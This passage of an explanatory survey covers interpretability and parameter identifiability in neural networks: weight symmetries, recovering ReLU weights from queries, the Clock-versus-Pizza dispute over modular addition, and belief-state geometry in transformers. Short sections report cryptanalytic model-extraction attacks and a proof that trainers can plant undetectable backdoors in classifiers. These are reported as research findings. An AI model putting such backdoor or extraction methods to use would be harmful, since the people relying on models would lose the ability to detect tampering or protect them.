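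The example with $k$ shows how a penalty on size has this effect. The combined size of $W_1$ and $W_2$ is $4 + 2k^2$, which is 22 when $k$ is 3 or −3 and 4 when $k$ is 0. The penalty therefore favours $k = 0$, where the two inputs have a similarity of 0. But the penalty doesn't determine the activity of individual units, because rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees changes the two patterns to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which are still at right angles, without making the weights larger.

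Noise in the weights has a similar effect to the penalty. Random errors in $W_2$ change the output more when the hidden activity is large, because the network multiplies that activity by $W_2$. Random errors in $W_1$ change it more when $W_2$ is large. Small errors of equal variance in all the weights add about 5.5 times as much output error to the network with $k = 3$ as to the one with $k = 0$. Braun and colleagues proved that the minimum representation-norm solutions are the most robust to this kind of noise when the variances are suitably scaled.

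Noise in the inputs does not help identify the weights, because its effect on the output depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, which is the same for every $k$. Accuracy on new data does not help either, because in these networks the hidden activity on the training data carries no information about the error on a second dataset.

Here, an investigator needs a premise about inductive bias, which could be that training kept the weights small. Braun and colleagues did not derive this premise from a learning algorithm, but they note that it fits research suggesting that gradient descent favours certain low-norm solutions. With a suitable premise, researchers can sometimes predict hidden representations from the source of the data, as a later section describes.

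The choice among solutions also affects comparisons between networks. One common test measures how well a linear formula predicts one network's hidden activity from another's. When Braun and colleagues applied it to simulated networks, the score depended more on which class of solution each network had than on whether the networks computed the same function.

### A single bend

A ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is a unit that replaces negative sums with zero. Consider a network with one such unit:

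$f(x) = 2 \cdot \max(0, 3x - 6)$

The incoming weight is 3, the bias (a constant the unit adds to its weighted input) is −6, and the outgoing weight is 2. The output is zero up to $x = 2$ and then rises by 6 for each unit of $x$, so $f(3) = 6$ and $f(4) = 12$. An observer who knows the function can see that it bends at $x = 2$ and that its slope changes there by 6.

The factors 2 and 3 cannot be determined from the outputs, because the same function can be written as $1 \cdot \max(0, 6x - 12)$ or $6 \cdot \max(0, x - 2)$. Multiplying the incoming weight and the bias by any positive number $c$ and dividing the outgoing weight by $c$ leaves every output unchanged. No number of queries could establish that the incoming weight is above 2, since the $D^*$ of that claim is zero.

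This is still far less freedom than a linear network has. If the hidden units in the earlier example are ReLU units and the input is (1, −1), the network with $k = 0$ has hidden sums of 1 and −1, which become 1 and 0, so its output is (1, 0). The network with $k = 3$ has sums of −2 and −1, which both become 0, so its output is (0, 0). Mixing the hidden units before the ReLU is applied has changed the function, and $W_2$ cannot undo the change. The only matrices $G$ that preserve the function for all weights are those that reorder the units or multiply them by positive numbers.

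The linear network has eight weights, but its function depends only on the four entries of the product $W_2W_1$. With ReLU units, the function typically depends on six independent combinations of the eight weights, because only the scale of each of the two hidden units is left undetermined.

A bend alone does not show on which side the unit is active. The function $2 \cdot \max(0, 6 - 3x)$ also bends at $x = 2$ with a slope change of 6, but its flat part is on the right. With a single unit, the flat part shows where the unit is inactive. In a larger network, other units add their own slopes on both sides, so an observer has to work out the active side separately.

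### Bends in deeper networks

In a network with two inputs, a first-layer ReLU unit switches on or off along a straight line, and the equation of that line gives the unit's weights up to a common factor. A second-layer unit receives the outputs of the first layer, so its line bends wherever it crosses the line of a first-layer unit that feeds it.

For example, suppose two first-layer units compute $h_1 = \max(0, x_1)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_2)$, and a second-layer unit switches where $2h_1 + h_2 = 2$. Where both inputs are positive, this boundary is the line $2x_1 + x_2 = 2$, with slope −2. Where $x_1$ is negative, $h_1$ is zero and the boundary is the horizontal line $x_2 = 2$. The boundary therefore bends at $x_1 = 0$, while the line $x_1 = 0$, where the first unit switches, stays straight. From this, an observer can tell that the unit with the bent boundary is in the later layer. The slope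 of −2 gives the ratio of the second-layer weights, 2 to 1.

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, turned this idea into a general proof that one can work out the number of layers, the number of units and the weights of every hidden layer, up to reordering and rescaling, from the boundaries at which units switch. The proof covers fully connected networks, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. It mainly requires that every boundary be visible as a change in the function and that the boundaries of any two connected units cross somewhere. Even then there are exceptions, but randomly drawn weights have zero probability of being one.

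They also described an algorithm that finds the boundaries by querying the network, without knowing its architecture in advance. In experiments on small trained and untrained networks, it accurately recovered the first layer of networks with several layers. It also recovered the second layer of two-layer networks, though it sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights.

*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) proves that two networks have the same weights, up to reordering and rescaling, if they have the same layer widths, satisfy certain geometric conditions and agree on a suitable region of inputs. An observer may therefore not need to know the function's values on every input to determine the weights to that extent.

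### How far recovery has come

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated a network's weights like the secret key of a cipher. They pointed out that nobody designs neural networks to withstand an attacker who chooses the inputs, which cryptographers took decades to achieve with ciphers. With about three million queries, they recovered a digit classifier of roughly 100,000 weights in under an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸ on any input.

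This precision relied on generous assumptions. The investigator knew the architecture, could submit any input and received the network's raw output, computed with 64-bit arithmetic. The network had a single output and only ReLU units. Carlini and colleagues thought that only the dependence on ReLU was fundamental to their approach, and later work has relaxed some of the other assumptions.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, removed the assumption that the architecture is known for fully connected ReLU networks. Their method guesses a layer's width and starts to recover the weights. The partial results show different patterns for right and wrong guesses, so the investigator can try widths one by one. Rolnick and Körding had already proved that the architecture is recoverable in principle, but Shen and colleagues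 report the first complete recoveries in practice of deep networks whose architecture was unknown.

Researchers have also applied these methods to larger networks. The 2020 method's computing time grew exponentially with the number of units. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reduced this to polynomial time and applied its method to an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million weights and biases.

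*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes a way to recover a network's weights from only the predicted class, without the raw outputs, although the number of queries roughly doubles with each additional unit. Noise is a greater obstacle for methods that look for bends in the function, and Rolnick and Körding acknowledge that adding noise to the outputs defeats their method.

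It also matters a great deal whether the investigator can choose the inputs. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (2026) reviews known results for networks with one hidden layer. An algorithm that can choose inputs and observe the outputs can learn any such ReLU network in time polynomial in its size, the desired accuracy and the bounds on its weights. It is not known whether a comparably fast algorithm exists when the inputs are instead drawn at random from a normal distribution, even for networks without biases.

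Many language models, including GPT-2, use smooth functions in place of ReLU, so they have no sharp bends to find. A network's function can still determine its weights without them. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) recounts that Charles Fefferman gave conditions in 1994 under which the function of a tanh network, which is smooth, determines its architecture and weights. *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) provides a practical method that doesn't rely on bends. It trains larger networks to reproduce the target's outputs, then clusters their hidden units to identify those of the target. The method worked on digit classifiers with three hidden layers of 30 units, but it failed on a small fraction of test networks.

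### Freedom that remains

Some ReLU networks have weights that no query can determine, beyond the order and scale of their units. Let two first-layer units compute $h_1 = \max(0, x - 2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, 1 - x)$, and let a second-layer unit compute

$\max(0, h_2 + w h_1 - 0.5)$

When $x$ is at most 2, $h_1$ is zero, so $w$ has no effect. When $x$ is above 2, $h_2$ is zero, and any negative $w$ makes the sum negative, so the unit outputs zero. The function is therefore the same whether $w$ is −1 or −100.

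Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe this and three other ways such freedom can arise. The simplest is a unit that never switches on, whose weights can all change slightly without effect. To see how common such freedom is, they drew 5,000 random settings of the weights for each of several architectures and estimated in how many independent ways small changes to the weights could alter the function. With three hidden layers, 25% of networks reached the maximum number when the layers were 5 units wide, 48% at 10 units and 66% at 15. With five hidden layers, the shares at the same widths were 1%, 3% and 5%.

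These figures may understate how much an investigator can recover, because a network misses the maximum even if only one of its weights is free, and the rest may still be recoverable. The figures also describe networks with random weights, and training could raise or lower the shares.

Grillo and Montúfar proved that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two units wide has some networks whose functions determine their weights up to reordering and rescaling of units. Any sufficiently small change to the weights of such a network gives another network of the same kind. The paper also constructs networks whose weights can vary continuously without changing the function, even though removing any unit would change it. By contrast, the smallest deterministic finite-state machine for a given behaviour is unique up to the names of its states.

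The function also does not determine how many units a network has. The example $2 \cdot \max(0, 3x - 6)$ could come from one unit with an outgoing weight of 2 or from two identical units with outgoing weights of 0.5 and 1.5. The larger network gives the same outputs as the smaller one, as with the modulo-4 counter for parity.

All of this assumes that the investigator can find the bends. Three ReLU units can produce a spike that rises from zero at $x = 5$ and returns to zero at $x = 5.002$, and an investigator who tests no point in between will miss it. When a network has thousands of inputs, such a component is much easier to hide. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can alter any classifier so that nobody without a secret key can efficiently find even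 one input on which it differs from the original.

### From weights to an explanation

Someone who recovers all the weights of a network knows what its developers knew when training ended. For the digit classifier, this is a list of about 100,000 numbers that specifies how strongly each pixel affects each hidden unit. The list describes the implementation completely, but it takes further work to find out whether the units respond to strokes, to whole shapes or to nothing that has a name.

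Recovered weights can even mislead, because their scale is arbitrary. Suppose three inputs A, B and C produce the hidden activity (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), so B is equally similar to A and C. If the first unit's scale is three times larger, the patterns become (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 1), and B's cosine similarity is 0.95 with A and 0.32 with C. Tripling the second unit's scale instead reverses these figures. In either case, the outgoing weights can be adjusted to keep the outputs the same. A copy recovered from queries therefore need not share the original network's scale, and a researcher who compared hidden similarities in the copy could group the inputs differently than in the original.

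Braun and colleagues showed the same freedom on a larger scale in a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits. They rescaled and duplicated units and made other changes that preserved the network's function. Afterwards, the similarities between its hidden representations no longer reflected the digit classes.

Interchange interventions, which copy a unit's activity from one input to another, avoid the problem of scale. They have the same effect on the output whatever the unit's scale, because the outgoing weight compensates for it. A recovered copy therefore gives an outside investigator a system to intervene on, which the original's outputs did not. But if the original contained duplicate units and the copy does not, a circuit may differ in size between the two.

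An investigator who has the weights may also still miss something important in them. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger version of their result for two simple training methods, one of which produces ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. By tampering only with the random numbers used in training, a malicious trainer can plant a component that no efficient test can detect, even with the weights and training data. This proof also rests on cryptographic assumptions, and it concerns deliberate concealment, so it does not imply that ordinary training hides anything in this way.

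## Modular addition and the dispute over its algorithms

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). In general, $(a+b) \bmod p$ is the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by $p$. Researchers who want to explain a network from its weights often start with this task, because small networks can learn it and all $p^2$ pairs of inputs can be checked. Several groups have examined such networks and disagree about which algorithms the networks use.

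### Numbers on circles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network replaces each input number with its embedding, a learned list of 128 values. It then applies an attention layer and a feed-forward layer of 512 ReLU units, and the output layer gives each of the 113 possible answers a logit, or score. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4.

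The researchers analysed the embeddings with a Fourier transform, which breaks a list of values into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were significantly present, and the later layers used five of them. At frequency $k$, the embedding of $a$ contains $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and adding 1 to $a$ rotates the point by $w$. The network therefore places the numbers on five circles, in a different order on each.

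To add two numbers, the network combines their coordinates using identities from school trigonometry:

$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$

$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$

The output layer then scores each candidate answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is 1 if $c$ is right. A wrong answer can score almost 1 on one circle, but the network adds up the scores from all five, and only the right answer scores 1 on every circle.

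Nanda and colleagues tested this account against the network. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the error, while removing all the other frequencies reduced it by 70%.

The network developed this algorithm gradually during training. It soon reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but approached 100% on other pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay that researchers call grokking. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the error hardly changed on either set, but removing the five frequencies from the logits increasingly worsened the answers on the training pairs. The network was starting to compute answers that it had first memorised. This change could be detected from the logits, but not from accuracy alone.

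### Two ways to use a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that networks can place numbers on circles and still add them in different ways. They named the algorithm above the Clock. For each circle, it has three steps:

1. Place $a$ and $b$ on the circle at the angles $wa$ and $wb$.
2. Add the angles to get a point at $w(a+b)$.
3. Score each candidate $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$.

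The Pizza starts the same way but works inside the circle:

1. Place $a$ and $b$ on the circle at the angles $wa$ and $wb$.
2. Find the midpoint between the two points. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre.
3. Double the midpoint's angle to get $w(a+b)$, and score each $c$ by $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)| \cdot \cos(w(a+b-c))$.

The extra factor in the Pizza's score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a real clock, where $p = 12$ and $w = 30°$, both 10 + 3 and 6 + 7 give 1.

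| | 10 + 3 | 6 + 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Angles of the two inputs | 300° and 90° | 180° and 210° |
| Sum of the angles, without full turns | 30° | 30° |
| Clock's score for 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clock's score for 0 or 2, the next best answers | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Midpoint | (0.25, 0.07) | (−0.93, −0.25) |
| Pizza's score for 1 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Pizza's score for 0 or 2 | 0.22 | 0.84 |

The two midpoints lie on opposite sides of the centre, at angles of 15° and 195°. Doubling these angles gives 30° and 390°, which are the same direction. A network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU units are enough to compute an absolute value. The simplest version in the paper gives about 27° for both midpoints, and the closest answer is 1, at 30°. The circuit that Zhong and colleagues traced in one trained network combined many more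 units and was more accurate.

The Clock has to multiply values that depend on $a$ by values that depend on $b$. Ordinary attention can do this because it multiplies information from each position by a weight that depends on the input. Zhong and colleagues trained one network with ordinary attention and another with constant attention, which gives all positions the same weight and so can only add information from them. Both networks learned to add modulo 59. They concluded that the network with ordinary attention used the Clock and the one with constant attention used the Pizza.

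A single Pizza circle fails when the inputs are directly opposite. For 10 + 4, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, so every answer scores zero. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the worst pairs modulo 59 give the right answer a score of only 0.027. When Zhong and colleagues kept just one circle of the constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

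### Evidence from the logits

Both full networks are always right, so an observer cannot tell them apart from their answers alone. With access to the logits, the observer can check whether the right answer's logit depends on $a-b$, as it does in the Pizza. Probabilities would also help, since the differences between logits can be calculated from them. In the example, the right answer's logit exceeds the next highest by 0.13 for both sums in the Clock, but by 0.03 for 10 + 3 and 0.13 for 6 + 7 in the Pizza.

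Zhong and colleagues isolated three circles of the constant-attention network in turn and compared its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. Because the two formulas share the factor $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, the Clock formula would explain about 80% on the paper's measure even for logits that followed the Pizza formula exactly. Zhong and colleagues did not report the same comparison for the network with ordinary attention.

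They did apply two other measures to both networks. Distance irrelevance is the average variation in the right answer's logit among pairs with the same $a-b$, divided by its variation over all pairs. A low value means that the logit depends mainly on $a-b$. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the other. Gradient symmetricity, which requires access to the embeddings, measures how similarly small changes to the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ affect a logit. The effects should be the same if the network simply adds the two embeddings. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37% for the constant-attention network and 33.36% for the other.

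There was already a sign that the Clock might be an incomplete explanation. Its formula gives the right answer a score of 1 for every pair, but when the researchers isolated circles in the network with ordinary attention, the right answer's logit varied with $a+b$. As an explanation, they suggested that the final scoring step was imperfect.

The architecture predicted the classification fairly well. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between the two extremes, networks with weak attention tended to look like Pizzas and those with strong attention like Clocks. Wider networks switched at a higher attention strength. But after several tries with a very wide network, the researchers obtained a Pizza with full attention. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers met their criterion for circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve,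 and the researchers left these for future work.

### One abstract algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that all these networks follow one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. In the exact theorem, the modulus is split into factors with no common divisor other than 1, and the remainders for those factors determine the answer. For example, to add 10 and 3 modulo 12, one can divide the sum, 13, by 3 and by 4. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. Dividing by 4 also leaves 1, so the answer must be 1, 5 or 9, and only 1 is on both lists.

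A prime modulus has no factors that the network can use. But a unit that follows a wave of one frequency is active only for numbers near each other on that frequency's circle, a set that McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. The order of the numbers differs from circle to circle, so as the network uses more circles, the sets around the right answer share fewer other numbers.

They also worked out how many circles are enough. Let $n$ be the modulus and $m$ the number of randomly chosen frequencies, each contributing one cosine to the score. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than $\delta m$ if

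$m > \dfrac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$

For $\rho = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.25$, six frequencies are enough for $n = 59$ and nine for $n = 590$. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

In this account, nearly all first-layer units are "simple", meaning that the unit's sum before the ReLU is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. Feed-forward networks of up to four layers kept perfect accuracy when the researchers replaced units with fitted waves of this kind. In transformers, the later layers also needed waves in $a+b$.

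### The disc and the torus

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenged the distinction between the Clock and the Pizza. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each, they took a group of first-layer units with the same frequency and recorded each unit's value before the ReLU for all 3,481 pairs of inputs. They then looked for the directions in which these values varied most.

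In both networks, the input pairs formed a filled disc, with two directions accounting for over 99% of the variance. The disc's coordinates are the sums of the two inputs' coordinates, or twice the Pizza's midpoint. If attention had already added the angles, pairs with the same answer would have given the same activity, and the pairs would have formed a circle. A third arrangement, the torus, keeps all four coordinates. It is shaped like the surface of a doughnut, where $a$ determines the position around one circle and $b$ the position around the other.

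| Shape | Coordinates | 10 + 3 | 6 + 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | $\cos(w(a+b)), \ \sin(w(a+b))$ | (0.87, 0.50) | (0.87, 0.50) |
| Disc | $\cos wa + \cos wb, \ \sin wa + \sin wb$ | (0.50, 0.13) | (−1.87, −0.50) |
| Torus | $\cos wa, \ \sin wa, \ \cos wb, \ \sin wb$ | (0.50, −0.87, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, −0.87, −0.50) |

The paper also contains a theorem about when each shape arises. It assumes that every unit in the group is simple, so that its sum has the form

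$\cos(wa + \phi) + \cos(wb + \psi)$

The phases $\phi$ and $\psi$ determine where the two waves peak. The theorem assumes that they are random and follow the same distribution, which must be spread out rather than limited to a few values. If $\phi = \psi$ in every unit, the group almost surely forms a disc. Otherwise it forms a torus.

The disc case follows from expanding the cosines:

$\cos(wa+\phi) + \cos(wb+\phi) = \cos\phi\,(\cos wa + \cos wb) - \sin\phi\,(\sin wa + \sin wb)$

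The two brackets are the disc's coordinates. They are the same for every unit, and only their weights vary. If the phases differ, the four terms no longer combine into two brackets, so the group needs all four of the torus's coordinates.

The theorem rules out the Clock's circle, but this follows almost directly from the first assumption, because a sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$ contains none of the products of the two that the Clock needs. The case against the Clock therefore depends on evidence that trained units are simple and have the assumed phases.

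Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four architectures and recorded which pair of inputs activated each unit most. In transformers with either kind of attention, and in feed-forward networks that add the two embeddings, this pair usually had $a$ close to $b$, as expected if the phases are nearly equal. Feed-forward networks that place the embeddings side by side gave a torus. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

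### How much of the dispute is about facts

McCracken and colleagues mostly do not contradict Zhong and colleagues, because their claim is more abstract. They compare their algorithm to a general method for searching a graph, which programmers can implement in different ways, and say that the features could come from "very different pizza or clock circuits". Both papers could be right, but an algorithm abstract enough to cover all these circuits reveals less about how any one of them works.

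Whether attention adds the angles before the first feed-forward layer is a factual question. Nanda and colleagues described most units in that layer using products of waves, whereas McCracken and colleagues used sums. These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because Nanda and colleagues fitted the units' activity after the ReLU and McCracken and colleagues fitted it before. A ReLU can create products out of a sum, as absolute values do in the Pizza algorithm. But Nanda and colleagues also reported that two of their model's four attention heads approximately computed products, which does conflict with the claim that the layer receives only sums.

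The evidence from the two downloaded networks favours the later account, because a disc that accounts for over 99% of the variance is hard to reconcile with a network that has already added the angles. But the published comparison shows only one group of units from one network of each kind. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained their own networks, but with different settings from those Zhong and colleagues used, including a much smaller penalty on large weights.

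Their appendices also show that the two kinds of transformer differ. Some units in networks with ordinary attention combine a simple wave with a wave in $a+b$, so attention does a little of what the Clock requires. Gradient symmetricity differed strongly between the two architectures and distance irrelevance differed moderately, although neither measure classified every network correctly. Ordinary attention therefore seems to add a small amount of multiplication to a mostly Pizza-like first layer.

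These results undermine the inference from the original logit measurements to the Clock, though not the measurements themselves. The feed-forward networks with a torus have no attention, yet they have high distance irrelevance and low gradient symmetricity, which Zhong and colleagues had taken as signs of a Clock. Logits can therefore distinguish two networks without identifying the algorithm of either, especially if the list of candidate algorithms is incomplete.

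Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also say that networks with a disc and networks with a torus implement the same algorithm, since both map pairs of numbers to a circle of answers and the disc is a flattened torus. Whether the algorithms count as the same again depends partly on the level of description. On the disc for $p = 12$, 10 + 4 and 11 + 5 both fall on the centre, although their answers are 2 and 4. On the torus they remain separate. The shapes therefore store different information, as the two parity machines do, and a network with a disc needs other circles to supply the missing information.

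Two algorithms can also appear to differ only because of how researchers analyze them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes how networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to need all frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. This was because researchers had arranged the numbers in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 is the second power and 4 is the fourth. Their product is the sixth power, which is 1. Arranging the numbers by exponent turns multiplication into addition and leaves only a few frequencies. The same paper calls the algorithm for modular addition fully reverse-engineered, which is hard to reconcile with the dispute over the Clock.

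### Deriving the circles from the training method

All sides agree that many of these networks use circles. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) showed in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* that one can sometimes derive this from the task and the training method, without looking inside a network.

Their premise concerns the margin, which is the smallest gap, across all inputs, between the logit of the right answer and the highest logit of any wrong answer. Making all the weights larger would increase this gap, so the definition fixes their total size. An earlier theorem states that if training minimises error plus a very small penalty on weight size, the best solutions approach the largest possible margin.

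Morwani and colleagues applied this to a network with one hidden layer whose units square their sums. For inputs $a$ and $b$, a unit contributes $(u_a + v_b)^2 w_c$ to the logit of answer $c$, where $u$, $v$ and $w$ are lists of weights. They assumed that the network has at least $4(p-1)$ hidden units and that the training data include every pair. They also measured size in a particular way, by cubing the length of each unit's list of weights and adding up the results. Under these conditions, every network with the largest margin has weights of the form

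$u_a = \lambda\cos(\theta_u + wa), \quad v_b = \lambda\cos(\theta_v + wb), \quad w_c = \lambda\cos(\theta_w + wc)$

with $\theta_u + \theta_v = \theta_w$. Each unit has a single frequency, and every frequency appears in at least one unit. Before squaring, such a unit's sum is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, which is also the form of the simple units. Squaring then produces the products that addition on a circle requires.

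Each unit uses a single frequency because splitting its weights between frequencies would reduce its average contribution to the margin. That contribution depends on the product of the strengths of $u$, $v$ and $w$ at each frequency, summed over all frequencies. If a unit splits its weights equally between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ and each product by a factor of $2\sqrt{2}$, so the two products add up to only 71% of the original.

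The network as a whole separates the right answer from the wrong ones more clearly when it uses all the frequencies. With only one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With $p = 59$ and each of the 29 frequencies contributing one cosine, the right answer scores 29 and every wrong answer scores exactly −0.5.

The task alone does not imply these weights. Morwani and colleagues constructed other weights that add every pair correctly without concentrating on a few frequencies. Those weights have a smaller margin, so the assumption about the training method rules them out, much as a penalty on size determined the hidden similarities in linear networks. In trained networks that met the theorem's conditions, nearly every unit had a single frequency. In ReLU networks trained with a more common penalty, about 90% of a typical unit's strength was at one frequency.

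The proof does not rely on a network's internals, but Morwani and colleagues set out to explain what Nanda and colleagues had already found there, so it is weaker evidence of predictive power than a forecast would be. It also does not show whether networks use the Clock or the Pizza, because the network in the theorem has no attention and squares its sums instead of applying a ReLU. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes similar features well outside the theorem's conditions, in an image-generating network trained on pictures of modular sums.

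The theorem's requirement that a network use all the frequencies is harder to extend to other networks. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of 56. McCracken and colleagues found that feed-forward networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings do use all the frequencies. They also found that adding embeddings or more layers reduces the number to a handful, but they do not know why.

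## Predicting internal states when the source of the data is known

Morwani and colleagues derived the circles of modular addition after other researchers had already found them inside networks. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) made their prediction first. They generated training data from a source they fully understood, calculated what an ideal predictor of that data would have to keep track of, and then looked for it in a trained transformer. This may be the most favourable setting for inferring internal states from training data.

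### What an ideal predictor has to track

The source was a hidden Markov model, which is always in one of several states and moves between them at random. At each step it emits a symbol, and an observer sees the symbols but not the states.

Suppose a source has two states, A and B. It emits 1 with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, and otherwise emits 0. After each symbol it stays in the same state with probability 0.9. An observer who starts with even odds sees a 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the source was in A when it emitted the 1 is

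$\dfrac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.80$

But the source may have moved since then, so the probability that it is in A for the next step is $0.80 \times 0.9 + 0.20 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. Researchers call such a probability a belief, and it is all the observer needs to predict the future. For example, the next symbol is 1 with probability $0.74 \times 0.8 + 0.26 \times 0.2 = 0.644$.

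A second 1 would raise the belief in A to 0.84, while a 0 would lower it to 0.43. If the 0 came before the 1, the belief would be 0.57, so an observer who only counted the ones would predict less accurately.

The same calculation works for any number of states. Let the row vector $\eta$ hold the current belief, and let $T^{(x)}$ be a matrix whose entries give the probability of emitting symbol $x$ and moving from one state to another. After the observer sees $x$, the new belief is

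$\eta' = \dfrac{\eta T^{(x)}}{\eta T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

### A shape computed before training

Every string of symbols leads to a belief about the source's state. Together, these beliefs form a shape, which is a set of points on a line when the source has two states. In the example, one symbol leads to a belief of 0.26 or 0.74, and two symbols lead to 0.16, 0.43, 0.57 or 0.84. Longer strings add more points, but all of them stay between about 0.13 and 0.87 because there is always a chance that the source has just changed state.

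When a source has three states, a belief about its current state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. Shai and colleagues used a three-state source called Mess3. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9, and each state has its own symbol, which it emits with probability 0.85. Updating on a symbol maps the whole set of possible beliefs to a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Further symbols do the same to the copies, so the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Anyone who knows the source's probabilities can draw this fractal before training a network.

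Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3 sequences. They ran it on every possible input and recorded its residual stream, the list of 64 values that each layer reads and adds to. They used linear regression to find the weighted sums of these values that came closest to the three probabilities in the belief. The results from the last layer formed the fractal when plotted.

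The fractal doesn't seem to be an artefact of the regression on 64 values. When the researchers fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs, the fractal still appeared in the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each input had the wrong one, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also became clearer during training as the network's predictions improved.

Mess3 is still an easy test in one respect. In the two-state example, a belief of $b$ in A means the next symbol is 1 with probability $0.2 + 0.6b$, so anyone who knows the right prediction can work out the belief. The same is true of Mess3, so a network trained to give those predictions might contain the fractal without tracking anything beyond the next symbol.

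A harder test used a second source, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. An observer who knows that the next symbol is a random bit gives it even odds whether it is the first or the second, but expects different things afterwards in each case. A network that tracked only the next symbol could treat these two situations as the same, but this network distinguished them. The distances between beliefs in its activity matched the distances between the true beliefs closely ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match) and the distances between next-symbol predictions poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$). However, the researchers found this structure only when they combined the activity of all layers, not in any single layer.

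Keeping this extra information can help a network trained only to predict the next symbol, because the information affects later predictions. For recurrent networks, an existing theorem implies that the best possible predictor must keep it. Shai and colleagues concede that the implication for transformers is much less obvious. A transformer can access earlier symbols, so it need not store everything at each position.

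### Many descriptions of one source

Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, much as many finite-state machines compute parity. Shai and colleagues expected networks to match the smallest description, in which two past sequences lead to different beliefs only if they imply different futures. A similar rule reduces a finite-state machine to its smallest equivalent.

Sometimes no ordinary hidden Markov model provides the smallest description of a source. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on a source called Bloch Walk. A hidden Markov model would need infinitely many states to generate its sequences, but a description that uses the mathematics of a single quantum bit needs only three numbers. The networks ran on ordinary computers, and their activity matched the three-number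 description better than it matched an approximation based on the last three symbols.

However, Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the sequences of random bits perfectly, even though linear regression cannot recover the belief shape from its activity. The linear format is therefore a finding about trained networks and doesn't follow from good prediction alone.

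### Five sources behind one stream of tokens

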